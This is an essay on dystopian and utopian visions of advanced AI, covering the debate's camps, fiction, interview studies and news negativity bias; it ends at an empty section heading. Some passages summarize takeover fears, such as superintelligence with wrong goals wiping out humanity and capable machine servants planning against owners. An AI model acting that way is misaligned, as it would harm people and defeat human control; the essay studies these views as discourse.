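# Dystopian and utopian visions of advanced AI, and how much following each has

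## What the claim says and how it can be tested

For as long as computer scientists have tried to build machines that match or exceed human intelligence, some people have looked forward to them and others have dreaded them. In a utopian vision, advanced AI makes life far better for nearly everyone, for example by ending disease, poverty or compulsory work. In a dystopian vision, it makes life far worse, with outcomes ranging from mass unemployment or tyranny to human extinction. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an AI able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces that idea forward to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who welcomed the overtaking of human intelligence and in 2005 called it inevitable, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in 2014 that it could end in catastrophe. Both started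 from much the same premise.

Many commentators hold that dystopian visions of AI have won out over utopian ones. The strong form of this claim is that AI futurism is dystopian and that utopianism about AI has no real following. In *Preserving NI in the age of AI*, the Indian entrepreneur and columnist Gopinath (2026) wrote of a "blitzkrieg of warnings" about AI in American and European media. Others add that people who warn about AI have more money and better organisations than those who promise a good future from it.

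The claim has several parts, and each needs its own evidence. Counting stories, articles and speeches can show whether dark visions outnumber hopeful ones. Surveys can show whether most people expect a dark future, and the two results could differ, since people may be eager to use chatbots even in a country where many films portray robots as killers. Budgets and institutions are a third subject. Unlike the other parts, the phrase "no real following" is close to an absolute statement, so one sizeable and lasting group of utopians would refute it, even if dystopians outnumbered them ten to one.

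The count also depends heavily on how broadly "dystopian" is defined. An analyst who includes people worried about unemployment will find far more dystopians than one who counts only people worried about extinction.

### Visions, forecasts, attitudes and policies

Writers on the subject tend to lump together four things that a person can say about the future of AI.

A vision describes a future without stating how likely it is, while a forecast gives the likelihood or timing of an outcome. The best-known forecast in this field is p(doom), a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some scholars doubt that such numbers mean much. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a July 2024 essay, listed in their essay index *At a glance*, that these probabilities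 are too unreliable to guide policy.

An attitude is a feeling or judgement that a person reports when a pollster asks, such as being more worried than hopeful. It need not rest on any particular vision. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics in the United States, reports that 56% of voters told NBC's exit pollsters in November 2026 that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters could give that answer whether they feared extinction or higher electricity bills. A policy position is a view about what governments or companies should do, such as halt development, regulate it, subsidise it or leave it alone.

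Imagine a researcher who puts p(doom) at 40%. She wants governments to pause development of the strongest systems because she thinks more time for safety research would lower the risk. She also believes that if the danger passes, AI will cure most diseases and free people from drudgery. Her vision of the end state is utopian, but her forecast is grim, she would tell a pollster she is worried, and she favors restrictive policy. Anyone who records only her forecast will call her a doomer (a label, usually hostile, for someone who thinks AI catastrophe likely) and miss her utopian vision.

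The combination exists outside thought experiments. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity, and calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who judge MIRI to be the largest and most established organisation concerned with existential risk from AI, also find in the statement the idea that AI could be a powerful force for good if its goals matched human ones. This is their reading of a single document, and "a force for good" is less than a utopia. The British magazine Prospect describes a stronger mixture in the ideas around Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, combining extraordinary prosperity and health with AI systems whose motives are unknowable and dangerous.

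People can also take AI's risks seriously without expecting rapid change or supporting drastic action. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called mass job loss and existential threats "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were doing research on them. But he expects AI's effects to take decades and opposes drastic government intervention.

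### Four camps

Journalists usually sort the debate into two sides. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense. But Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced systems, so he doesn't fit easily on either side. Oldenburg and Papyshev use three groups, and a fourth has become prominent since 2025.

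The first camp warns of catastrophe. It includes MIRI and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Many in this camp have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and was an early source of money and people for work on AI risk. They generally expect AI to surpass humans at nearly everything, perhaps soon, and they call for research on controlling such systems and for international limits on building them.

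Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible because they expect great benefit from it. The best-known statement of this position is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which says that no material problem exists "that cannot be solved with more technology". Andreessen foresees growing abundance and possibly a civilisation among the stars, and he regards regulation and pessimism as the main threats to that future. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, holds similar views.

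Critics of present harms think both camps distract from what AI already does to people through surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as a representative text. DAIR's members want technology that answers to marginalised communities, and they insist on the right to refuse harmful systems. They also write about better futures, though these have little to do with superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to count these critics as dystopians simply because they are critical.

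The fourth camp expects ordinary technological change. Its founding text is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they present this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They argue that utopians and dystopians both mistakenly treat AI as something like a separate species with a will of its own.

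Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow because it happens in four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn the method into products. Individual people and firms adopt the products, and adoption then spreads through society, which they call diffusion. A sudden advance at the first stage has little effect until the later stages catch up, and each of those has its own causes of delay. In safety-critical work, adoption is slow because it is hard to know how a complex system will behave in use. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Elsewhere, adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Electric power barely raised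 measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's large effects, good and bad, to take decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

The AI Futures Project answered in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It objects that hospitals with sepsis tools are the most cautious adopters, while the pace is set by the least cautious, such as doctors and lawyers who have taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Its main objection rests on a forecast that within two to ten years AI systems will do enough AI research to enter a loop of self-improvement, and that the resulting systems will be able to overcome the obstacles that slow AI's spread. Narayanan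 and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so no improvement in its design will remove them. They disagree with the AI Futures Project on a factual question that nobody has settled, which is how far a very capable system could get around such limits. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan conceded that his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as the example.

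In their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many readers accept their account of the economy but remain unconvinced on safety. They favour resilience, meaning defences spread widely across society, over nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Some critics of AI's present harms reject the fourth camp's vocabulary entirely. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) objected to that label.

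This last camp complicates any count of optimists and pessimists, because its members are neither. It may be large. Narayanan and Kapoor report, based on their own conversations and not a survey, that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries already thought along the same lines before reading their work, although they write that the superintelligence worldview "currently dominates the discourse".

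The four camps differ in their views of the future, and political alliances cut across them. Gage counts six factions in American AI politics: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The AI Populists, for instance, think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, a view people can hold without having an opinion on superintelligence.

### Why pictures of the future matter

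Two bodies of work in the social study of science give a reason to count visions of advanced AI, even though most of these visions will turn out wrong.

The first is the sociology of expectations, which a group of European scholars developed from around 2000. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced it in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Its practitioners study what people do with a prediction now, not whether it will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking at the future instead of looking into it. They argue that promises matter most before a product exists, when nobody can yet demonstrate its value but backers have to keep paying. Nerlich (2017) explains that when people portray the future in a certain way, they set off actions in the present, such as investments, that help to bring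 that future about. The history of AI begins with such a promise. In 1955, before the machines they hoped to build existed, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" to present a research programme and, as Rehak (2025) notes in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, to solicit funds for it.

The second is the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a desirable future reached through technology and backed by institutions. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares nuclear power in two countries. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment", while in South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development". The two states responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement. *The Sociotechnical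 Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, adds that imagined futures help justify new investment in science and technology.

The theory fits hopes better than fears. In her later definition, which Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, Jasanoff speaks of "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". This leaves out feared futures such as human extinction, but the American case suggests that a desired future can include a feared one, as something a competent state prevents. Oldenburg and Papyshev extend the concept to AI risk in roughly this way. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about AI and disruption have "performed so well". He notes that scholars have studied the popularity of such visions much less than their uses inside research,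 although popularity affects which research gets funded.

Neither theory specifies how large the effect is. The United States and South Korea differed in many ways besides their visions of nuclear power, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in policy came from those visions. Still, the two literatures justify treating a vision's following as something that has consequences.

### Four yardsticks

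Jasanoff's definition also covers most of what is needed to measure a vision's following. Public performance of the vision shows its prominence, the number of people who hold it shows belief, and the institutions that keep it alive show organisation. The sociology of expectations adds another measure, the money a vision attracts.

Prominence is how often people encounter a vision. Researchers can measure it as the share of films, news articles or speeches in a defined sample that mention the vision. This share is weak evidence of persuasion, because it includes columns that quote a prediction of doom in order to mock it.

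Belief means how many people in a defined population think the vision is likely or true. The earlier distinction between attitudes and forecasts matters most here, because a respondent can feel uneasy about AI without predicting a catastrophe. A result for AI researchers is also weak evidence of what voters believe.

Money here means what people spend to spread a vision or act on it, and the hard part is deciding which vision the spending supports. The utopian total could be almost nothing if only the cost of writing manifestos counts, or far larger than the dystopian total if every dollar that AI companies raise counts. Some money is hard to assign to either side. Gage places Anthropic's political donations on the safety side, for example, but Anthropic earns its revenue by building advanced AI. A fair comparison has to state which dollars it includes and compare the same kinds of spending,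 such as grants with grants and campaign spending with campaign spending.

Organisation is the capacity to act together over years, through institutes, staff, members and a recognised place in lawmaking. A group's organisation need not match its political spending. In Gage's account, the AI Ethics faction has influence but no political spending, and the Pragmatists shape the text of bills but stay out of campaigns. Accelerationists show the reverse pattern, with political spending but less formal organisation. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose a founding text for each of three groups. They took two from research institutes, but for accelerationism they used one venture capitalist's manifesto because formal organisations are less common there.

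## Why fiction supplies detailed dystopias and few utopias

Novels, films and television are probably the best-known source of ideas about the future of AI, according to *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of the methods people use to picture it. Many famous examples are dystopian. In *The Terminator* (1984) a military computer system tries to exterminate humanity, and in *The Matrix* (1999) machines keep people captive in a simulated world. But writers have reasons to produce such stories whatever they believe about AI, and some of these reasons existed long before computers.

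### Why happiness is hard to write

A plot usually follows someone who wants something and meets an obstacle. In a perfect society, nobody is ill, poor or afraid, so the characters have nothing urgent to do and the reader has little reason to wonder what happens next. A dystopia supplies conflict, because a character running from a killer robot has an aim and an enemy from the first page.

Avin adds commercial reasons. Authors and scriptwriters earn more when their work is popular, and a Hollywood film costs so much that it has to please a broad audience. An entertaining future need not be a likely one. Films also tend to give AI a body, usually a robot's, because audiences find a physical character easier to follow than an algorithm or a network. This probably favours dystopias, since a robot makes a good villain, while much of the good that AI might do, such as finding new drugs, would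 be dull to watch. Critics and audiences also seldom judge a film by whether it prepared them for the future, so its author loses little if its vision is misleading.

The need for conflict explains why storytellers avoid utopias, but not why utopias seem unattractive even in books with hardly any plot. George Orwell took up that problem in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", which he wrote as John Freeman (1943) for the left-wing weekly Tribune. He began with the Cratchits, the poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, whose Christmas dinner is one of the few convincing pictures of happiness in English fiction. He thought it convincing because the family is usually hungry and Christmas comes only once a year. A writer who makes the happiness permanent loses that contrast.

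Orwell found the same failure in other attempts to describe a good world. Everyone would like to abolish war, poverty, disease and overwork, yet he doubted that anybody wanted to live in the worlds H. G. Wells imagined without them. Jonathan Swift attacked human society forcefully in *Gulliver's Travels*, but the wise horses he admired come across as dreary, living without passion and seeming almost glad to die. Preachers could describe hell in terrifying detail but fell back on words like "bliss" for heaven. So the imbalance between vivid bad worlds and vague good ones existed long before anyone worried about machines.

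Orwell concluded that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except as relief from effort or pain. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. This would explain why ideas of paradise change from age to age. Overworked and poor people pictured it as endless rest in a city paved with gold. The promise that AI will end compulsory work is also a promise of relief, and it is most attractive to people who are tired of working.

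His argument rests on books he chose himself, and a reader who enjoys Wells's utopias can disagree. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a survey of how much people like utopias. He collected descriptions from existing writings, wrote some more, and had several hundred people rate them online. No description averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. In the highest-rated one, people could do whatever they liked as long as they left others alone, and technology made everything affordable. He hadn't expected it to win, because most respondents identified with the political left. A utopia he had built around government did very badly. The essay gives no rating of present-day life for comparison, so it is hard to tell how bad a score below 4 is.

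Karnofsky thinks that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull for roughly Orwell's reason. People get meaning from challenges, and much of their friendship and humour depends on some kind of friction. They sound homogeneous because an author who describes daily life has to choose a particular way of living, and any one way appeals to only a small part of the population. When everyone in the book lives that way, the society starts to look totalitarian. They sound alien because readers value many things about their present lives that they could not list, and those things are missing from the fictional world. Karnofsky suspects that most people a thousand years ago would have found a description of today's world horrible, although he thinks life is now probably much better.

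Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day, change workplaces whenever they like, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each detail sounded to Karnofsky like an improvement on real life, but when he pictured the whole community, he saw fake smiles and an unspoken pressure not to complain. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is famous as a dystopia even though its citizens have peace and plenty. Karnofsky suggests that a utopia is easy to turn into a dystopia because describing any very different society in enough detail already makes readers uneasy.

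Writers of utopias also face disagreement about what a perfect society would be. In 1888 the American writer Edward Bellamy published *Looking Backward*, a utopia of industrial organisation. According to notes from Aberystwyth University, its bureaucratic and machine-like character appalled the English socialist William Morris, who answered with his own utopia, *News from Nowhere* (1890). Morris kept machines for irksome work and did without them wherever people enjoyed working by hand. Half a century later Orwell, also a socialist, complained of that book's "watery melancholy". Dystopias don't divide readers in this way, because people who disagree about how to spend their free time still agree that they don't want robots to kill them.

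An author can avoid the quarrel by staying abstract and promising only freedom and plenty, as Karnofsky's best-scoring description did, but then readers have nothing to picture. Karnofsky calls this a paradox but does not think it is fatal. He thinks the problem lies in describing a far better world, not in the idea of one, and he looks for a way around it in a follow-up essay, *Visualizing Utopia*. Orwell preferred to leave out the detail. He thought socialists were fighting for human brotherhood, in which people would stop cheating and killing each other, and that trying to foresee such a world closely would only confuse matters. On his account, people can work all their lives for a better future without being able to describe it, so a shortage of detailed utopias is poor evidence that few people want one.

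### How a hope turns into a fear

Dystopian stories about AI also use the same machines as utopian ones. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. They paired immortality with inhumanity, ease with obsolescence, gratification with alienation, and dominance with uprising.

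Immortality is the hope that AI will give people much longer lives. The matching fear, inhumanity, is that they will lose their identity in the process. Someone who replaces failing organs, and later parts of the brain, with machinery may eventually stop being the person who wanted to live longer.

Ease is the hope for a life free of work. It comes with the fear of obsolescence, because a machine that can do all of a person's work also makes that person unnecessary. In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), machines meet every need of the last humans, who have become helpless.

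Gratification means that AI fulfils people's desires. If it also fulfils their desire for company, people may stop needing one another and become alienated. The film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, shows both the hope of gratification and the fear of alienation.

Dominance is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, for example as a weapon. This hope leads to the fear of an uprising, because a machine strong enough to defeat its owner's enemies may also be strong enough to defeat its owner.

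Cave and Dihal argue that each hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the machine, or of how far they depend on it. In the summary of a lecture for the University of Cambridge, Dihal says that a machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil human hopes, and that those qualities would give it enough autonomy to refuse. A machine servant that can work out what its master wants, make plans and deal with surprises could also plan against him.

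This makes a dystopia easy to write. The author can start with the hopeful version and create a plot by changing who is in control. The author of a utopia would have to keep humans in control to the end and find the conflict elsewhere.

The scheme sorts visions by kind and does not measure how common each kind is, so its four hopes and four fears do not mean that half of all AI stories are hopeful. The scheme does show that hope is a regular part of writing about AI, which someone who looks only at how stories end will overlook.

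### Counts and exceptions

A count of hopeful and hostile machines in fiction would be better evidence than an impression, but it is hard to make, starting with the choice of works. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) consulted 15 experts from Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, then worked with seven of them, six critics and one writer, to select 115 fictional AI systems. They coded nine characteristics of each system and used statistical methods to identify four groups: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The groups differed on two scales, intelligence and humanity.

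Those scales describe what a machine is like, and a highly intelligent, very human machine can be a friend or a murderer. The sample would not give a fair ratio anyway. Osawa and colleagues chose the systems partly for the diversity of their intelligence, so a strange, obscure computer could be included as easily as a famous robot. Measuring prominence would require weighting each work by its audience. Avin points out that marginalised writers have often used science fiction to make themselves heard, but the most popular works take most of the attention. Printed science fiction could therefore contain many hopeful AIs while the public knows only a handful of hostile ones.

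The evidence on popular Western film is mainly the judgement of people who study it. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) review that scholarship in *Envisioning AI futures* and report that well-known films about AI and robots tend to contain dystopian elements. Scholars most often mention machines that develop minds of their own and turn on humanity. This reasonably supports the claim that dystopias dominate on screen, but it doesn't show what proportion of films are dystopian.

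*Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are well-known exceptions, and Karnofsky judges them to be probably the most successful utopian visions today. In the Culture, benevolent machines far cleverer than people run a society in which nobody has to work. Both series create conflict by setting most of the action where the advanced civilisation meets hostile ones, so readers and viewers learn that life at home is good but spend little time there.

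Isaac Asimov, who disliked the habit of treating every artificial creature as a Frankenstein's monster, gave his fictional robots three laws that forbid them to harm people and require them to obey. His robots are mostly well-meaning, but Osawa and colleagues note that most of the stories in *I, Robot* depend on behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the laws alone. Asimov took his plots from malfunction and misunderstanding instead of rebellion.

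Japanese robot stories are another common counterexample. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952, is a robot child who protects people, and Doraemon is a robot cat from the future who helps an unlucky schoolboy. Both robots are friendly, but neither series shows a perfect society, so a count of friendly machines would overstate the number of utopias. Vicsek and Pinter cite cross-national research finding that Western science fiction had influence all over the world, while some Asian countries kept more distinct traditions. A claim about AI fiction in general should therefore not rest on Hollywood alone.

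### The imagination gap

Researchers have often studied whether science fiction makes people afraid of AI, sometimes through experiments. Vicsek and Pinter instead studied whether it limits what people can imagine. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest aged 19 to 23, half between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

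Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and started with whatever came to the student's mind about AI and robots. The interviewer then asked the student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future, 50 to 100 years away, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part, the interviewer asked what the student thought would actually happen. Separating visions from forecasts let Vicsek and Pinter notice when the two differed. They also compared what students said about themselves with what they did, for instance by checking whether someone who said the good future was easier to imagine had described it more fully.

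The students had little trouble describing a bad future. Many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*, and they spoke of uprisings, machine dictatorship, alienation and people no longer being needed. About a third used a title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. One student's whole answer about a negative future was "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway. Some had picked up the plots from friends or internet jokes, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

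The students' good futures were short and general. They hoped that AI would cure diseases and take over dangerous jobs, but many could say little about how people would live. The most common theme was ease, and the typical picture was a smart home in which robots cook, clean and wash the dishes. Some students did describe a good future in detail, drawing on their own imagination, news about current AI, games, and the opening scenes of films, before things go wrong. Those scenes fit the pattern of hopes that turn into fears, since films about AI disasters often begin with the hope. Only a few students named a film or series as a source of a positive vision, and their examples were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. *Elysium* is an odd choice, because its paradise is a space station for the rich that shuts out everyone left on Earth.

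More than half of the students said that the negative future was easier to talk about. One made the argument from plot, saying that bad futures have "more potential for drama or story." Some of those who found the good future easier said that they tried to stay optimistic, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect wishful thinking in some of these answers. They call the overall pattern an AI futures imagination gap.

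The students expected something quite different. Most thought that the disasters in films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. They thought the extreme scenarios were unlikely and usually put them 100 to 200 years away, while many thought a moderately good future with helpful robots was achievable. A few had even become more positive about AI because the films seemed unfairly negative to them. Dystopian visions were more vivid to these students, but they found modestly hopeful ones more credible, so a record of only the films they mentioned would have made them look pessimistic.

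The students' good and bad futures also differed in scale. The bad ones usually involved conscious machines and the collapse of civilisation in a world unlike the present, while the good ones resembled today's world with less housework. Vicsek and Pinter regard this as part of the gap, because the students could extend current trends but had trouble imagining a society organised differently. They also warn that the vivid scenarios can distract from nearer problems such as algorithmic bias, and that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film.

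Students' answers in the interviews changed after ChatGPT came out. In 2021–22 AI was still largely speculative for them. Several said they had only used assistants such as Siri, which they did not count as real AI, and their main picture of its future often came from films. By 2024–25 many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on fiction. They still worried about AI, but their worries were closer to the present, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. In the earlier interviews students often assumed AI would not create real art for the foreseeable future, an assumption that had largely disappeared by the later ones. Some thought rapid progress had made the old film plots more believable, while others said using the tools had shown them how exaggerated the films were. Personal experience also gave students more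 material for imagining good futures, but many still found it hard to do so.

Different students took part in each period, which weakens the comparison. With only thirty people, part of the change could come from who happened to be in each group, and news coverage changed along with the technology. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that the sample is small and unrepresentative. They expect that young people have seen more dystopian stories than older people have, which would widen the gap, and they cite research in which young and educated people were less afraid of AI. The most important limitation is that the study excluded technical students. People who have never studied how AI works have few sources other than stories for a detailed good future, while a medical researcher who uses AI to search for drugs could describe one benefit at length without drawing on any film. The result shows how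 interested laypeople might talk, but it may not hold for people who build AI or work with it.

The cause of the gap is also less certain than the gap itself. Vicsek and Pinter blame a lack of hopeful stories for people to draw on, and include that cause in their definition. Orwell's argument suggests that good futures may instead be hard for anyone to describe, which would explain why both films and students lack them. If the cause is a lack of stories, more hopeful fiction should help, and Vicsek and Pinter welcome efforts such as the contests for stories about a good 2045 run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. If happiness itself is hard to describe, new stories will tend to bore people as the old utopias did. The sixty interviews cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody in the sample had grown up with many AI utopias.

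### Do experts show the same gap?

An earlier set of interviews comes close to a comparison group. For *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* (2023), Hautala and Heino interviewed 35 people, six of them women, who research, develop or apply AI and robots outside the large American and Chinese companies. They asked each person about the best, the worst and the likely future, between autumn 2018 and summer 2019.

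Hautala and Heino arranged the answers along three lines, each running from a best to a worst future. The first runs from a future in which people and AI live side by side and have time for meaningful lives to one in which AI controls or destroys humanity. The second runs from shared invention in a democratic society to growing inequality and dependence on technology. The third runs from a sustainable economy with dispersed power to one that corporations control.

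The practitioners' good futures were often more concrete than the students'. One described a transport system in which cars and trains are aware of each other and nobody owns a car that sits idle at the roadside. Another wanted AI to track what was in people's fridges, so that shops could stock what households actually eat and tell people when they had too little fibre. Others talked about cures for particular diseases, industrial processes that use fewer natural resources, and better planning of food production. One who suggested better food planning then wondered whether famine persists because nobody has the will to end it.

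Some of the practitioners' answers resembled those in the Budapest interviews. They hoped that AI would take over boring work, and two of them pictured a world like *The Matrix*. But the vaguest of the three lines was the one with the machine takeover at its far end. Both the hopeful and the catastrophic pictures on that line were sketchy, and people became specific when they turned to medicine, food, transport or corporate power. For this group, detail seems to have depended more on knowledge of a subject than on how dark the imagined future was.

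The experts who described the most extreme dystopia mostly thought the likely future would resemble the best one. Those who expected something close to the worst future worried about the few corporations that hold most of the data, and many of these experts, who worked in small companies and universities, felt powerless to change this. Hautala and Heino suggest that the first group may be hopeful because its members can imagine such a terrible alternative, but the interviews cannot test this guess.

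This evidence is only suggestive. Hautala and Heino did not measure which future was easier to imagine or interview laypeople for comparison, so their interviews can neither confirm nor rule out a gap among experts. The interviews also took place years before ChatGPT, and the practitioners did not foresee how quickly such tools would arrive. Most believed AI would one day match human intelligence, but their estimates ranged from 15 to 300 years. An expert in 2026 might describe a takeover in much more detail.

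*Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in that literature and found most of them neutral or utopian, nearly the reverse of the Budapest students' habit. This is probably because engineers who cite a fictional robot are often looking for a feature to build, such as a natural voice. The finding is therefore evidence of how fiction is useful to designers, but only weak evidence of the futures they expect.

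There is better evidence that experts can produce detailed good futures with help. Vicsek and Pinter describe a 2025 study, co-authored by Vicsek, that used backcasting with AI experts. In backcasting, participants agree on a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. The experts produced a rich picture of AI tied to well-being, nature and justice. The study cannot show whether their expertise or the method made the difference, so students using the same method might do as well.

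Scholars disagree about which stories are missing. Vicsek and Pinter contrast their view with that of Chubb and colleagues, who in 2020 interviewed 25 academics working on AI and its future. Those academics thought that the dominant stories swing between threat and the promise that technology will solve everything, and they blamed science fiction, the media and large technology companies. This was their impression, and Chubb and colleagues did not sample the stories themselves. The academics favoured realistic accounts of what AI does in ordinary life and of what people want from it. Vicsek and Pinter want bolder visions, provided they do not hide inequality behind technological optimism. If the academics are right about the technology companies, hopeful visions of AI are already plentiful outside fiction, and laypeople lack a hopeful vision that they would recognise as their own.

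## Whether the news favours frightening accounts of AI

Journalists choose which events to report and how to word the headlines, readers choose what to open, and social media platforms choose what to show them. If people pay more attention to bad news, each of these choices could favour frightening accounts of AI, even if nobody involved has a view about its future. Researchers have counted what newspapers print to try to find out whether this has happened.

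### Why bad news gets read

Negativity bias is the tendency of bad information to draw more attention and carry more weight than good information of equal size. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that the bias appears in infancy and persists in adults as a fast, automatic response. People also give negative information more weight when they make decisions or learn about others. One explanation is that knowing about a danger lets a person avoid it. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites research showing that people process bad events more thoroughly and remember them better, but it also describes opposing evidence. The "Pollyanna hypothesis" holds that people tend to use positive language, and Twitter users generally wrote about happy things. Both findings can be true, because people may write cheerfully and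 still look first at whatever seems threatening.

News sites have a commercial reason to exploit this bias. Most users spend less than five minutes a month on the 25 leading news sites combined, so sites benefit from headlines that attract even slightly more clicks.

Robertson and colleagues measured the effect with records from Upworthy, an American website that spread stories through social media. Its editors often wrote 25 headlines for a story, then showed the most promising ones at random to different visitors. The headlines in each test led to the same story, so a difference in clicks came from the presentation, not the events. The archive covers 22,743 experiments between January 2013 and April 2015, with about 105,000 variations. Robertson and colleagues excluded tests in which the headline never changed and analysed the remaining 12,448, which contained 53,699 headlines that visitors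 had seen more than 205 million times.

The researchers used a dictionary to count positive words, such as "love", and negative ones, such as "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by a relative 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by a relative 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add roughly three clicks per 10,000 views. That hardly matters for one story, but a site that tests every headline and keeps the most-clicked versions will gradually use more negative wording.

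Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive news, so even readers who came for it clicked more on bad news. It was also a clickbait site, which limits what the study can show about newspapers. Robertson and colleagues sorted the stories by topic, but none of the topics was technology.

The researchers had predicted that words expressing fear would raise clicks, but those words lowered them. Words expressing sadness raised clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. These experiments therefore give no reason to expect a headline warning of human extinction, which relies on fear, to get more clicks than a sad headline about an illustrator who has lost her job.

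Fear may influence what people share more than what they click on. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private while sharing is public, and that earlier research linked fear and anger to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* describes how, if users post more links to negative articles, such articles become more common on social media and journalists have a reason to write more of them. A frightening story about AI could therefore spread widely on social media without attracting an unusual number of readers on the newspaper's own site.

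Editors can only choose from the stories that reach them, and many stories about AI start with the companies that make it. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media led by J. Scott Brennen. It found that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism scholar Marisa Porto says that reporters rarely go back to ask whether a product worked, because newsrooms reward whatever is new.

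This pushes coverage towards the positive, though companies also make some of the alarming claims. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow News that prominent people in AI had said their products would put most people out of work, and that reporters have to ask about such remarks. Grants that pay journalists to cover AI also influence what gets written. These pressures work against each other, so the overall direction of coverage can't be deduced from them.

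### Coverage before ChatGPT

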